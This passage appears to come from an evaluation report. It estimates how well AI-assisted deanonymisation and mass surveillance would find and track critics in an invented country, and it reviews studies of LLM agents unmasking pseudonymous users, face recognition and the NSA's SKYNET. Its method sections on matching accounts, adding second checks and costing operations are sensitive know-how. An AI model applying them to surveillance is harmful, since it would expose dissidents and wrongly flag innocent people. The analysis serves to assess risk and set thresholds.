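Lermen and colleagues gave their agent a summary of each Hacker News user's posts and let it search the web. Across 338 accounts, the agent gave 226 correct answers and 25 wrong ones and abstained on 86, which leaves one account unexplained. The 90% precision is therefore based on 251 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 93%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

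The main problem with this result is who the users were. Population size matters less, because the agent could already search the whole web. All 338 users had linked to their LinkedIn profile in their public Hacker News biography, so they were not trying to hide. The researchers had a language model remove the users' names, handles and personal websites, but it left in employers, universities and the names of colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Two smaller tests on Reddit users, who had also revealed their names, gave 52% recall at 72% precision for 25 academics, and 25% recall at 90% precision for 36 people discussing their careers.

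Lermen and colleagues argue that this bias inflates recall but not the rate of wrong guesses, because a well-calibrated attacker who learns less about someone should abstain more often.

Data from *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) can be used to check this argument. Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people, removed the names, and had 15 model configurations try to identify the interviewees. When only high-confidence names are counted, average recall was 51% and precision was 90% for professors, compared with 6% and 48% for actors. These figures imply about six wrong names per hundred professors and six or seven per hundred actors. The rate of wrong names was similar in both groups, as Lermen and colleagues would expect, and precision was lower for actors because the models correctly identified far fewer of them.

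The 90% precision measured on Hacker News may not hold for people who reveal less, even if the agent makes no more mistakes per person. The agent guessed wrong for 7.4% of the 338 accounts. If that rate stayed the same but recall fell from 67% to 20%, precision would drop to 73%.

Recall also depends on whom the researchers exclude before the attack starts. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, started with 125 interviews with scientists, published by Anthropic, and selected the 24 that mentioned a published work. An agent proposed a match with very high confidence for seven of them, and Li confirmed six by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The six confirmed matches are 25% of the attempts but 4.8% of the scientists. Lermen and colleagues' nine identifications from the same interviews are 27% of their 33 attempts and 7.2% of the scientists.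 Wen and Li later tried all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, most of them with people in other jobs, and found 43 apparent matches, or 3.4%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a threshold, which has to count everyone the actor is searching for.

Other tests have a similar bias. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), a study of re-identification from search-engine data, targeted people with a lot of public information about them, such as lawyers. It therefore gives no estimate for a randomly chosen user, and warns that the risk for other groups may be lower.

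### Recall in larger populations

A clue that identifies someone in a small group may be useless in a large one. *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (2022) gives the example of a birth date, which will probably single out one person in a group of 365 but not in a big city. In the invented country, about 2,000 adults would share each full date of birth if their ages were spread evenly over 70 years.

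Lermen and colleagues reversed the task to measure the effect of population size. They started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among up to 89,000 on Hacker News. Their system summarised every account, picked the 100 whose summaries were most similar to the profile, and used one model to choose the best candidate. A stronger model checked the choice and gave a confidence score, which determined whether the system answered or abstained.

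| Candidate accounts | Recall at 90% precision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | Measured |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | Measured |
| 1 million | About 45% | Extrapolated |
| 100 million | About 27% | Extrapolated |

The extrapolations come from a line that the researchers fitted to their measurements, where N is the number of candidates:

Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

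Every tenfold increase in candidates therefore lowers the result by about nine percentage points. If each of the 40 million people with usable text in the invented country has one account, the line gives 31%.

The line fits the measured points well, but 40 million is about 450 times the largest pool the researchers tested. Their other extrapolation, from Reddit histories split in two, gives about 35% at 1 million candidates, ten points lower than the LinkedIn test. They warn that this extrapolation has large margins of error. The figures are even less certain at higher precision. For 89,000 candidates at 99% precision, the paper reports recall of 45.1% in its main results and 33.0% in its discussion of scale, without explaining the difference.

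The amount people write can affect an attack's success more than the number of candidates does. In a test that matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users whose two profiles shared one film and 48.1% for those whose profiles shared ten or more. That gap is larger than the one between 1,000 and 100 million candidates in the table.

Small tests can also understate the difference between a weak method and a strong one. Choosing the most similar summary, with no further reasoning, achieved 47.6% recall among 1,000 candidates and 26.6% among 89,000. The full system's recall was 1.4 times as high on the small pool and twice as high on the large one. An evaluator who compares two models on a pool of 1,000 might therefore underestimate how much the newer one would add across a country.

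The decline with population size also occurs outside language models. *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning* (2024) found that a model that recognises people by their electricity use became less accurate as the population grew from 2 to 67,309.

A state can partly avoid the problem by using its own data to shrink the pool. If someone's posts reveal their town and rough age, and the population register lists 5,000 people who match, the fitted line gives a recall of 66% instead of 31%. But if the model infers the wrong town, the right person is no longer in the pool.

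### Accounts with no match

Here, "base rate" can mean either the chance that an account has any match among the candidates or the share of the population that belongs to the target group. The two can differ greatly. In the invented country, the register lists every adult, so nearly every domestic account has a match in it, but only one adult in a thousand is a target. When a foreign intelligence service has a list of 5,000 exiles, everyone on the list is a target, but hardly any account on a global platform belongs to one of them.

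The chance of a match affects the identifying stage. Lermen and colleagues' table assumes that it is 100%, and so do many other tests. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), for example, AI agents matched film ratings to one of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users, and exactly one user was always correct. When some accounts have no match, the attacker should abstain on them, and any name it gives is wrong. Lermen and colleagues write the resulting precision as:

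Precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the chance that an account has a match, and TPR is recall. FMR is the share of accounts with a match for which the attacker gives the wrong name. FPIR is the share of accounts without a match for which the attacker gives any name.

The paper reports that its attack still has about 9% recall at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 has a match, but the evidence for this is thin. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match, and the attack would find nine of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could make only one wrong guess across all million accounts.

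The test included only 5,000 accounts without a match. One wrong guess among them would equal 200 in a million and give a precision of about 4%. The attack must therefore have made no wrong guesses on these accounts at its strictest setting. This also explains why recall levels off at 9% as matches become rarer, since a false positive rate of zero produces no false positives in a population of any size.

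But even with no errors in 5,000 attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as 600 per million. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, found by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. At that rate, precision would be 1.5%. To rule out more than one wrong guess in a million, the researchers would have needed about three million accounts without a match. The 9% suggests that some people are very easy to identify, but it does not measure what would happen at this scale.

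### When few accounts belong to targets

The share of targets in the population affects the screening stage. Suppose the security service in the invented country screens 40 million accounts, one for each adult with usable text, and 40,000 of them belong to people in the target group. Its model has an assumed recall of 70% and an assumed false positive rate of 1%.

The model correctly flags 28,000 targets. It also wrongly flags 399,600 people, or 1% of the other 39,960,000. Only 28,000 of the 427,600 flags are right, so precision is 6.5%. On a test set with equal numbers of targets and non-targets, the same model would have a precision of 98.6%.

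| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 399,600 | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 39,960 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 3,996 | 87.5% |
| 0.008% | About 3,100 | 90% |

To reach 90% precision, the false positive rate must fall to about 0.008%, or one in every 13,000 non-targets wrongly flagged. A test on a few hundred people can't show that the rate is this low. Even if the model flagged no one by mistake, the evaluator would need to test about 38,500 non-targets to be reasonably confident. These should be ordinary members of the population, because people who never discuss politics would be too easy for the model to rule out.

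Precision also rises with the number of people the regime targets. If it widened the target group to 4 million of the 40 million, the same model would find 2.8 million of them and wrongly flag 360,000 other people, for a precision of 89%. A threshold that requires a minimum precision would therefore be easier to meet for mass persecution than for a search for a few organisers.

### A second look at the flagged accounts

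A false positive rate of 1% is less of an obstacle than it appears, because the service does not have to act on the first set of flags. It could have a stronger model or a person review the 427,600 flagged accounts. If this review removed 99% of the false flags and kept all the correct ones, 3,996 false flags would remain and precision would rise from 6.5% to 87.5%.

But the calculation assumes that the second look clears people the first one wrongly flagged as reliably as it clears anyone else, which is unlikely. Some people closely resemble the targets, such as a journalist who reports on protests or a student who shares posts about them without organising anything. The first model wrongly flags them because of what they write, and a second model that reads the same text will often make the same mistake.

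Suppose some of the 399,600 false flags are lookalikes of this kind, and the second look removes only half of them but still removes 99% of the rest.

| Lookalikes among the false flags | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,996 | 87.5% |
| 5% | About 13,800 | 67% |
| 10% | About 23,600 | 54% |
| 20% | About 43,200 | 39% |

If only one in ten false flags is a lookalike, nearly half the final list is wrong. An evaluator should therefore test the second look on the first model's mistakes, because a fresh sample of non-targets would contain few lookalikes and give an overly optimistic result.

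Wen and Li checked their results on the Anthropic interviews by repeating the attack. After they had rerun some unclear cases, their agent had named a specific person with high confidence in 72. They then ran each of these cases up to four times and kept it only if the same name came up at least three times, at least twice with high confidence. This left 42 cases, and another method added one more. Repetition tends to remove names the agent hit on by chance, but it can't remove a mistake the agent makes every time. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how many of the 43 are mistakes of this kind, because the interviewees' names are not public.

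A second check works better if it uses different evidence from the first. The service could compare a flagged person's posts with travel records, or send an officer to interview them. The second check would also rule out some real targets by mistake, and the estimate for the whole operation has to include those losses.

### Face recognition in large galleries

Face recognition has more public evidence about large populations than text analysis does. NIST tests algorithms by having them search for a photograph in a gallery of known faces. The main collection in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) had 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. NIST (2019) writes the miss rate and the false positive rate as functions of gallery size, so that each error rate is tied to the number of people in the gallery. Privacy researchers could usefully report their attack results in the same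 way.

Larger galleries are harder because, as NIST explains, they contain more people who look similar. If one comparison between two strangers has a probability f of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N people is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

With a false match probability of one in 10 million per comparison, the chance that a search returns at least one false match is 0.1% for a gallery of 10,000 people, 15% for 1.6 million and 70% for 12 million. An operator with a larger gallery can require a closer resemblance, but will then miss more of the people it is looking for.

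The best algorithms still do very well. On its page *NIST Validation*, the Japanese manufacturer NEC reports a miss rate of 0.17% at a false positive rate of 0.1% on police mugshots in NIST's 2022 test. Street cameras produce much worse images. The choice of images matters even within NIST's tests. NIST (2021) reports that every algorithm's miss rate fell after a change that mostly concerned profile views, tattoos of faces and faces printed on T-shirts.

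Applying NEC's two error rates to two different searches shows how much base rates matter. Suppose a million people in a city walk past police cameras, and 1,000 of them are on a watchlist. The system would correctly flag 998 people and wrongly flag 999, so about half the alarms would be false. If the police instead photographed 1,000 protesters and looked them up in a register that contained all of them, the system would find about 998 and make almost no mistakes. The algorithm is the same, but everyone in the second search is a target and has a match. The example ignores differences in gallery size and image quality, which would change both results.

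Police also use face recognition in a way that makes low precision normal. In his slides, Grother, who works on NIST's tests, distinguishes "lights out" identification, where the system decides alone, from investigation, where a person reviews a list of candidates it returns. If the list has eight candidates and only one can be right, at least seven of the eight are wrong, but an officer can check eight faces in a few minutes.

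### SKYNET

The best-known example of the base-rate problem in surveillance is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces NSA slides from June 2012 about a search for al-Qaeda couriers among roughly 55 million phones in Pakistan. The NSA trained an algorithm on the travel and calling patterns of six of the seven couriers it knew about, then tested whether the algorithm could find the seventh among 100,000 random phones.

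When the NSA set the algorithm to find half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that this rate would produce about 99,000 false hits among 55 million phones. The NSA then added training data from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers, which reduced the rate to 0.008%, or about 4,400 false hits.

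This is the same false positive rate that gives 90% precision in the invented country, but couriers are much rarer than protest organisers. If there were 200 couriers in Pakistan, the algorithm would flag 100 of them and 4,400 other people, so precision would be about 2%. Precision would reach 90% only if there were around 79,000 couriers.

The rates are also doubtful. Seven couriers are too few to distinguish a miss rate of 50% from one of 20% or 80%, and the 0.008% rate rests on only eight phones out of 100,000. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that the data scientist Patrick Ball called the method "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how the NSA trained the algorithm. The headline claims more than the slides support, since they describe the findings as preliminary and do not show that anyone acted on the list.

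When the NSA ran the improved algorithm on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring ones were already under surveillance. The NSA took this as a sign that it was on the right track, which may be true, but the overlap doesn't show how many of the other 479 belonged to couriers. The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore belonged to a man whom the slides list as working for Al Jazeera. He is a good example of a lookalike, because a journalist who meets militants travels much as a courier does. A second look at the same phone data would probably flag him again.

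### Whether false positives make mass surveillance useless

Critics of mass surveillance often argue that it can't work, because when targets are rare, investigators waste time on false leads. This is a strong argument against programmes like SKYNET. It applies best when there are very few targets, when each lead takes a lot of work to check, and when a court will demand evidence before anyone acts.

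It is much weaker for a state that wants to find its critics. In the invented country, the service would have to check about 1,000 randomly chosen accounts to find one target, but only about 15 of the accounts that the model flags. If each check took 15 minutes, 60 full-time employees could check all 427,600 flagged accounts in a year. Their wages would add to the total cost, but a national security service could easily find the staff.

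A repressive state may also decide not to check the flags. Its arrests can still deter protest even if they include many innocent people, because deterrence depends on how much protesting raises a person's own risk. In the example, someone who organises a protest has a 70% chance of being flagged, and someone who doesn't has a 1% chance. Organising a protest therefore makes a person 70 times as likely to be flagged, even though more than nine in ten flags are wrong. The wrong flags may also frighten many other people into avoiding anything that looks like protest.

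Wrongly flagging people is also a harm in itself. If one person in five were imprisoned for five years, as assumed earlier, the wrongly flagged people would lose 399,600 person-years, about 14 times as many as the targets. The model's mistakes can also be hard for an innocent person to disprove. When Wen and Li's models had the right person in their search results but gave another answer, they named a specific wrong person 82% of the time, and to the police that name would look just like a correct one.

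A developer should therefore not treat low precision as evidence that a model is safe. If the model in the example had a false positive rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be more useful to the service but would wrongly flag 360,000 fewer people. This could make the model more or less dangerous, depending on what the service does with its list.

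## Combining separate results into an end-to-end estimate

The security service in the invented country can track someone only if the person has written something the model can use, the screening flags them, the service finds their name, and it then keeps their record current. Most privacy tests measure only one of these stages. An end-to-end estimate combines the stage results into the share of the target group that the service tracks. Multiplying the rates gives this share only if researchers measured each rate on members of the target group who had passed all the earlier stages.

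### The chain rule

By the chain rule of probability, coverage is:

Coverage = P(text) × P(flagged | text) × P(identified | flagged) × P(current | identified)

The vertical bar means "among". For example, P(identified | flagged) is the share of correctly flagged targets whom the service then names correctly. Each rate applies only to people who passed all the earlier stages.

The rates in this table are assumptions, like everything else about the invented country.

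| Stage | Rate | Out of | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has usable text | 80% | 50,000 in the target group | 40,000 |
| Flagged by the screening | 70% | 40,000 with text | 28,000 |
| Correctly identified | 55% | 28,000 flagged | 15,400 |
| Record kept current | 90% | 15,400 identified | 13,860 |

Coverage is 27.7%, or 13,860 people, which is a little over half of the 25,000 in the proposed threshold.

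Two of these rates are generous. The 55% is about what Lermen and colleagues measured with 89,000 candidates, but their fitted line gives 31% for 40 million candidates, which would reduce coverage to 15.6%. The 70% assumes that the service's second check of flagged accounts never rules out a real target. If it ruled out one in ten real targets, coverage would fall to 24.9%.

Published rates can rarely be combined like this, even when they come from the same data. In the two tests on Anthropic's interviews with scientists, Li attempted 19% of the interviews, and Lermen and colleagues succeeded in 27% of their own attempts. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2%, but this isn't the end-to-end success rate of either experiment, because the two teams selected different interviews.

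### Bounds when the overlap is unknown

If the four percentages are instead shares of the whole target group, and the overlap between the groups is unknown, coverage has an upper and a lower bound.

Coverage can't exceed the smallest of the four stages' rates. A person must be identified to be tracked, and only 55% of the group can be identified, so coverage is at most 55%. It reaches 55% if everyone who can be identified also passes the other three stages.

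For the lower bound, count the failures. Out of 50,000 people, 10,000 have no usable text, 15,000 escape the screening, 22,500 can't be identified and 5,000 have records that go out of date. That makes 52,500 failures, enough for every person to fail at least once, so coverage could be zero. For n stages with rates r₁ to rₙ, the general formula is:

max(0, r₁ + … + rₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ coverage ≤ min(r₁, …, rₙ)

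In the example, the four rates add up to 2.95. Subtracting 3 gives −0.05, but coverage can't be negative, so the lower bound is zero. The range of 0 to 55% includes the 50% threshold, so these rates alone don't determine whether the service would reach it.

Knowing how the stages work can narrow the range. If the service can flag and identify people only from their text, the 35,000 people it can flag and the 27,500 it can identify are all among the 40,000 with text. At least 22,500 people must then be in both groups. Even if all 5,000 outdated records belonged to them, 17,500 would remain, so coverage would be between 35% and 55%.

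This whole range is above the 27.7% from the chain rule, although both calculations use the same percentages, because 55% of the whole group is 27,500 people, while 55% of those flagged is only 15,400. An evaluator therefore needs to check what a published rate is a percentage of before using it.

### Why the same people pass every stage

People who write a lot are easier to flag and easier to identify, while careful dissidents are harder at both stages. Suppose the 40,000 people with usable text are half frequent writers and half careful ones, with these invented rates:

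| Group | Flagged | Identified, if the service tries everyone | Flagged and identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 frequent writers | 95% | 85% | 16,150 |
| 20,000 careful writers | 45% | 25% | 2,250 |
| All 40,000 | 70% | 55% | 18,400 |

The averages are still 70% and 55%, and multiplying them predicts that 15,400 people are both flagged and identified. The true number is 18,400, because most of the people the screening flags are also easy to identify, and 66% of them are identified. If 90% of the records stay current, coverage is 33% instead of 27.7%.

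Multiplying rates from separate random samples of the target group therefore tends to underestimate coverage. But researchers rarely have random samples, and testing on easy targets causes a larger overestimate. If all the volunteers were frequent writers, the evaluator would measure rates of 95% and 85% and estimate coverage at 58%, well above the threshold.

Test samples lean towards frequent writers. For their test on Reddit histories split in two, Lermen and colleagues required at least 100 comments in each half and three years of activity overall, which excluded anyone who opens a new account every few months.

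The amount of data can also affect how much better one model looks than another. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, GPT-5 matched 79% of people to their Netflix history from two film ratings and 99% from eight. Claude 4.5 matched 53% from two, with large variation between runs, and 97% from eight. An evaluator who tested the models only with eight ratings per person would find almost no difference between them, but the difference could be large for people who reveal little.

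An average can also hide which people are tracked. In the invented example, the service tracks about 73% of the frequent writers and 10% of the careful ones. If the people who run the opposition are mostly careful, the damage to the movement may be smaller than the 33% average suggests. Evaluators should report the two groups separately if they can.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

A single figure such as 27.7% looks more certain than it is. If the identification rate is between 45% and 65%, coverage is between 23% and 33%, or about 11,300 to 16,400 people.

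The other rates are uncertain too. Suppose the share with usable text is between 70% and 90%, the screening flags between 60% and 80%, and between 85% and 95% of records stay current. Coverage is then 16% with every rate at its lowest and 44% with every rate at its highest.

The errors in the four estimates probably have a common cause. If real dissidents are more careful than the people in the tests, every rate is too high. Independent errors would partly cancel out, giving a range of roughly 20% to 35%, but since these errors are probably linked, the wider range is safer to report. All of it is below 50%, so under these assumptions the service falls short of the threshold even though nobody knows the exact coverage.

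### Finding the stage that limits the result

To find the limiting stage, set each rate to 100% in turn and leave the others alone.

| Stage made perfect | People lost at this stage before | New coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Usable text | 10,000 | 34.7% |
| Screening | 12,000 | 39.6% |
| Identification | 12,600 | 50.4% |
| Keeping current | 1,540 | 30.8% |

Identification limits the result most because it has the lowest rate. When rates are multiplied, perfecting the stage with the lowest rate always raises the result the most. The number of people lost at each stage is a less reliable guide, because more people enter the early stages. Screening and identification lose almost the same number of people here, but perfecting identification would add nearly twice as much coverage as perfecting screening.

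Even with perfect identification, the service would only just reach the 50% threshold. It could more plausibly get there if several stages improved together. With usable text fixed at 80%, the service would reach 50% if the other three rates were each about 85.5%. A developer that monitored only the weakest stage could miss the combined effect of these improvements.

A better model can't make people write more, so usable text depends on the actor's data. The rate for keeping records current is the least certain of the four, because none of the identification tests followed people over time. Keeping 90% of records current for people identified at the start of the year means losing fewer than 1% a month. If the service lost 3% a month and recovered none of them, only 69% would be current at the end of the year, and coverage would fall to 21%.

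The limiting stage can also change with the precision the actor wants. In Lermen and colleagues' test on split Reddit histories, a search picked 15 candidates for each person and a stronger model chose among them. The 15 included the right candidate for about 80% of people, which capped the share the attack could identify. At 90% precision, the full attack came fairly close to that cap, so the search caused much of the loss. At 99% precision, the attack identified only about a third of people. Most of the loss then came after the search, because reaching that precision required discarding low-confidence matches that were correct.

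### Wrong names

In the example so far, the service gives either the right name or no name. If identification has 90% precision instead, the 15,400 correct names are 90% of all the names the service gives for real targets. It therefore gives about 17,100 names for these targets, of which about 1,700 are wrong. Coverage is still 27.7%, because it counts only correct identifications.

Most wrong names belong to people outside the target group, who may be arrested for a target's posts. The target remains free. The 1,700 do not include people whom the screening wrongly flagged. The service might name those people correctly, in which case they would not lower the precision of identification. An end-to-end estimate should therefore report coverage, wrong names and wrong flags separately.

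### Tests of whole chains

Researchers can avoid much of this arithmetic by running several stages on the same people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is an early example from phishing, where an attacker sends deceptive emails to get people to click a link. In the study, AI researched each recipient online, wrote a personal email and sent it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, named the right person but contained little useful information in 8%, and described the wrong person in 4%. In the fully automated group, 54% of recipients clicked, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

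The 54% includes the effect of bad profiles, which is the main advantage of testing the whole chain. But the study split only 101 participants into four groups, and with about 25 people in a group, the true rate could plausibly be between 35% and 72%. Participants had given their university affiliation and field of study when they signed up, which made them easy to find, so the 4% error rate doesn't apply to anonymous accounts. Only 60 participants showed any activity after signing up, so some may never have seen the email. The models are now two years old, and the study's design is more useful than its numbers.

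Wen and Li provide a more recent test in AgentDoxx, their set of 822 synthetic interviews. They recorded whether the interviewee's name appeared in the agent's search results and whether the agent then gave the right answer. Once the name had appeared, agents were right 91.2% of the time on average. Multiplying this average by each model's own search rate reproduces the measured result closely:

| Model and setting | Name appeared in results | Multiplied by 91.2% | Measured success |
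|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 26.6% | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 43.1% | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 42.0% | 38.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum reasoning tested | 53.3% | 48.6% | 48.1% |

The chain rule works well here because Wen and Li measured the second rate on the cases that had passed the first. Search is the limiting stage in their results. If GPT-5.6 Terra always recognised the right name in its search results, its overall success rate would rise by only about five percentage points, whereas if its searches always found the name, that rate would be around 91%.

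The 48.1% is still too high an estimate for an actor who needs reliable names, because an answer counted as correct if any name in it was right. When Wen and Li kept only high-confidence names, precision was about 94%, but the model covered about 36% of the interviews. They also warn against treating their figures as population estimates, since everyone in the set had chosen to disclose their identity publicly.

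An end-to-end test can give a misleading score of zero if the model withholds its answer. Wen and Li told the models not to identify anyone and retested them on 143 interviews that at least one model had previously solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then identified nobody, but the right name had appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. Someone who could read those results might make the identification with another model. Evaluators should therefore record what happens at each stage as well as the final answer.

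Tests of complete investigations are rare. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies on AI and related methods for investigations that use publicly or commercially available information. It found much more work on collecting and analysing information than on verifying it, and no standard benchmark for comparing systems. Only one system built for such investigations had a measured rate of fabricated output, which was 4% under favourable conditions.

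The review also shows how much results on a component test can differ from results on a realistic one. On a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. In another study, models had to sort raw reports, search for context and write an assessment, as analysts do. None met the analysts' standard on the most complex parts. GPT-4o is an old model, so these results don't show what current models can do, but they are a good reason not to use a multiple-choice score as a stage rate.

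*How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a newer benchmark that asks agents to repeat an investigation into a swarm of OpenAI agents that had colluded through a message board. The best models recovered up to 51% of the findings and did better with more time. The 51% can't be used as coverage because the subjects were AI agents and it measures a share of findings, not a share of people. But the same design could work for surveillance if researchers had an investigation of consenting people for agents to repeat.

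### Choosing between the two methods

Multiplying component results takes little work, shows which stage matters most, and lets an evaluator replace one rate when a new model comes out. But the estimate can be wrong if the components interact. Lermen and colleagues found that having a model rank proposed matches by comparing them in pairs improved the attack on split Reddit histories. In their test with film discussions, the same technique reduced recall at 90% precision from 8.7% to 3.6%, perhaps because the comparisons used a weaker model than the one that had proposed the matches. An evaluator who applied the gain from the first test to the second would have predicted an improvement when recall actually fell.

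A whole-chain test includes these interactions and can estimate coverage with a fairly small sample. If an evaluator ran the operation on 100 representative volunteers and tracked 28 of them, the 95% confidence interval would be about 20% to 37%, which excludes 50%. Estimating how many people the service would wrongly flag takes a far larger sample.

Time is a bigger problem, because a full test of the hypothetical operation would take a year and the model might be obsolete by the end. The best compromise is probably to run screening and identification together on the same volunteers, then follow the people identified for a few months and extrapolate the rate at which records go out of date. Multiplying by that extrapolated rate would then be the only step in the estimate that depends on a guess.

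### Common errors

Double counting can make an estimate too low or too high. In the phishing study, multiplying the 88% of profiles that were good by the 54% click rate would give 48%, which is too low because the click rate already reflects the bad profiles. Counting accounts as people makes an estimate too high. If the service identified 15,400 accounts and their owners had 1.2 accounts each on average, it would have found about 12,800 people.

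Two methods can also identify the same people. Three of the models Wen and Li tested identified 15% to 28% of interviewees without web search. Adding that share to the success rate with search would count many people twice. For example, Kimi K3 often guessed a name before its search results arrived and used them only to confirm it. When Wen and Li repeated those cases without search, it still got 81% of them right.

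Evaluators can easily mix model generations by mistake because the literature spans several years. If they combined a screening rate from GPT-4 with an identification rate from GPT-5.2, the result would describe neither an old operation nor a current one. An operation can use several models, as Lermen and colleagues did to save money, but it is an error to combine rates from systems that nobody has tested together.

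People may also change their behaviour once they know about the surveillance. If the share with usable text fell to 60% and the identification rate to 40%, coverage in the invented country would fall from 27.7% to 15%. Some precautions work better than others. On the 143 interviews, masking names, places and similar details reduced average success only from 75% to 62%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34%, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. A dissident would find it hard to keep up the false details for years, and they would not protect old posts that someone has already copied.

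Finally, a stage rate depends on the data the attacker had. The 55% in the example resembles a result that Lermen and colleagues obtained with LinkedIn profiles, which list jobs and schools. The invented service has a population register, which might list addresses and birth dates instead. Since people may discuss their work online more than their addresses, the service's rate could be lower than the test's. But if the country required platforms to record every user's real name and share it with the service, identification would be almost perfect without any AI. Coverage would reach 50.4%, and the service would pass the threshold with the same model.

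## Calculating the cost per tracked person

A surveillance threshold could be measured in cost, because models often do work that people could already do. Lermen and colleagues write that their attack relies on the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the models mainly make the work cheaper. Pseudonymous users used to have "practical obscurity", meaning that someone could unmask them, but it was too expensive to do to everyone. A threshold that covered only abilities no human has would miss the loss of this protection.

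### The price of following one person

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) puts a price on the privacy protection that comes from surveillance being difficult. It starts from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about police who had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices considered this a search under the US constitution, though for different reasons. Justice Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, so the police rarely did it, but Alito gave no figures for the cost.

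Bankston and Soltani estimated that an FBI agent costs about $50 an hour and that following someone covertly takes five agents. Fitting and removing a GPS device takes four hours of agents' time, and the device has a monthly fee of $40.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Two agents in a car following a radio beeper | $105 to $113 | $70,760 |
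| GPS device | $0.36 to $10 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier | $0.04 to $5.21 | $30 to $2,800 |

The hourly ranges depend on how long the operation lasts and, for phones, on the carrier.

Bankston and Soltani derived a rule of thumb from these figures that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance costs without it. The rule fits the court's decisions. A beeper costs a little under 40% as much as five cars, and in 1983 the court allowed police to use one to follow a car on public roads. GPS tracking for 28 days costs less than a hundredth as much as a beeper. Bankston and Soltani admit that the one-tenth cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

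Their example of the FBI's capacity is more persuasive than the rule. When the court decided *Jones*, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. Following 3,000 people covertly with five agents each would take 15,000 agents, but the FBI had 13,785. That calculation also assumes that every agent works 24 hours a day. If each works 2,600 hours a year, round-the-clock coverage would take about 50,000 agents. A lower cost therefore lets a state follow more people, as well as spend less on each.

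The estimates leave out the cost of equipment and of reviewing the data. If an agent spent ten hours studying a suspect's movements, the GPS operation would cost $740 instead of $240. Language models make this kind of analysis cheaper, so an estimate for AI surveillance has to include its cost.

### The formula

For an operation like the one in the invented country, the calculation is:

Cost per tracked person = (fixed costs + staff + screening + second looks + identification + continued watching) / correctly tracked persons

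Each of the last four costs equals the number of cases times the price per case. Fixed costs include computers, software and the engineers who build the system. If the system lasts several years, each year's total should include only that year's share of the fixed costs.

The cost per tracked person is the money spent on everyone, including people whom the service flags by mistake, can't identify or loses track of, divided by the number of people it successfully tracks. A less accurate model therefore costs more per tracked person even if its price per query is the same.

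### Why cost per attempt is misleading

Privacy papers usually report the cost per attempt. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per account they tried to identify. At $4 each, their 338 attempts would have cost $1,352, or about $6 for each of the 226 correct names. The difference between $4 and $6 is small because every account in the test belonged to someone the researchers wanted to find.

Most accounts in a country belong to people who don't interest the invented service. Screening one account might cost a cent, but the service screens 40 million accounts and tracks only 13,860 people. That is 2,886 accounts for each tracked person, so screening would cost about $29 per tracked person.

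### The result for the invented country

All the prices in this table are assumptions, though the $4 for identification is the top of Lermen and colleagues' range.

| Item | Cases | Price per case | Total | Per tracked person (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 40 million accounts | $0.01 | $400,000 | $29 |
| Second looks | 427,600 flagged accounts | $0.50 | $213,800 | $15 |
| Identification | 31,996 remaining accounts | $4 | $127,984 | $9 |
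| Continued watching | 17,598 named people | $100 | $1,759,800 | $127 |
| Fixed costs and staff | | | $2,000,000 | $144 |
| All items | | | $4,501,584 | $325 |

The 31,996 accounts belong to 28,000 targets and 3,996 other people whom the second look did not rule out. The service names 55% of each group, or 15,400 targets and 2,198 other people. It can't tell the two groups apart, so it watches everyone it has named for a year. By the end, only 13,860 of the targets count as tracked.

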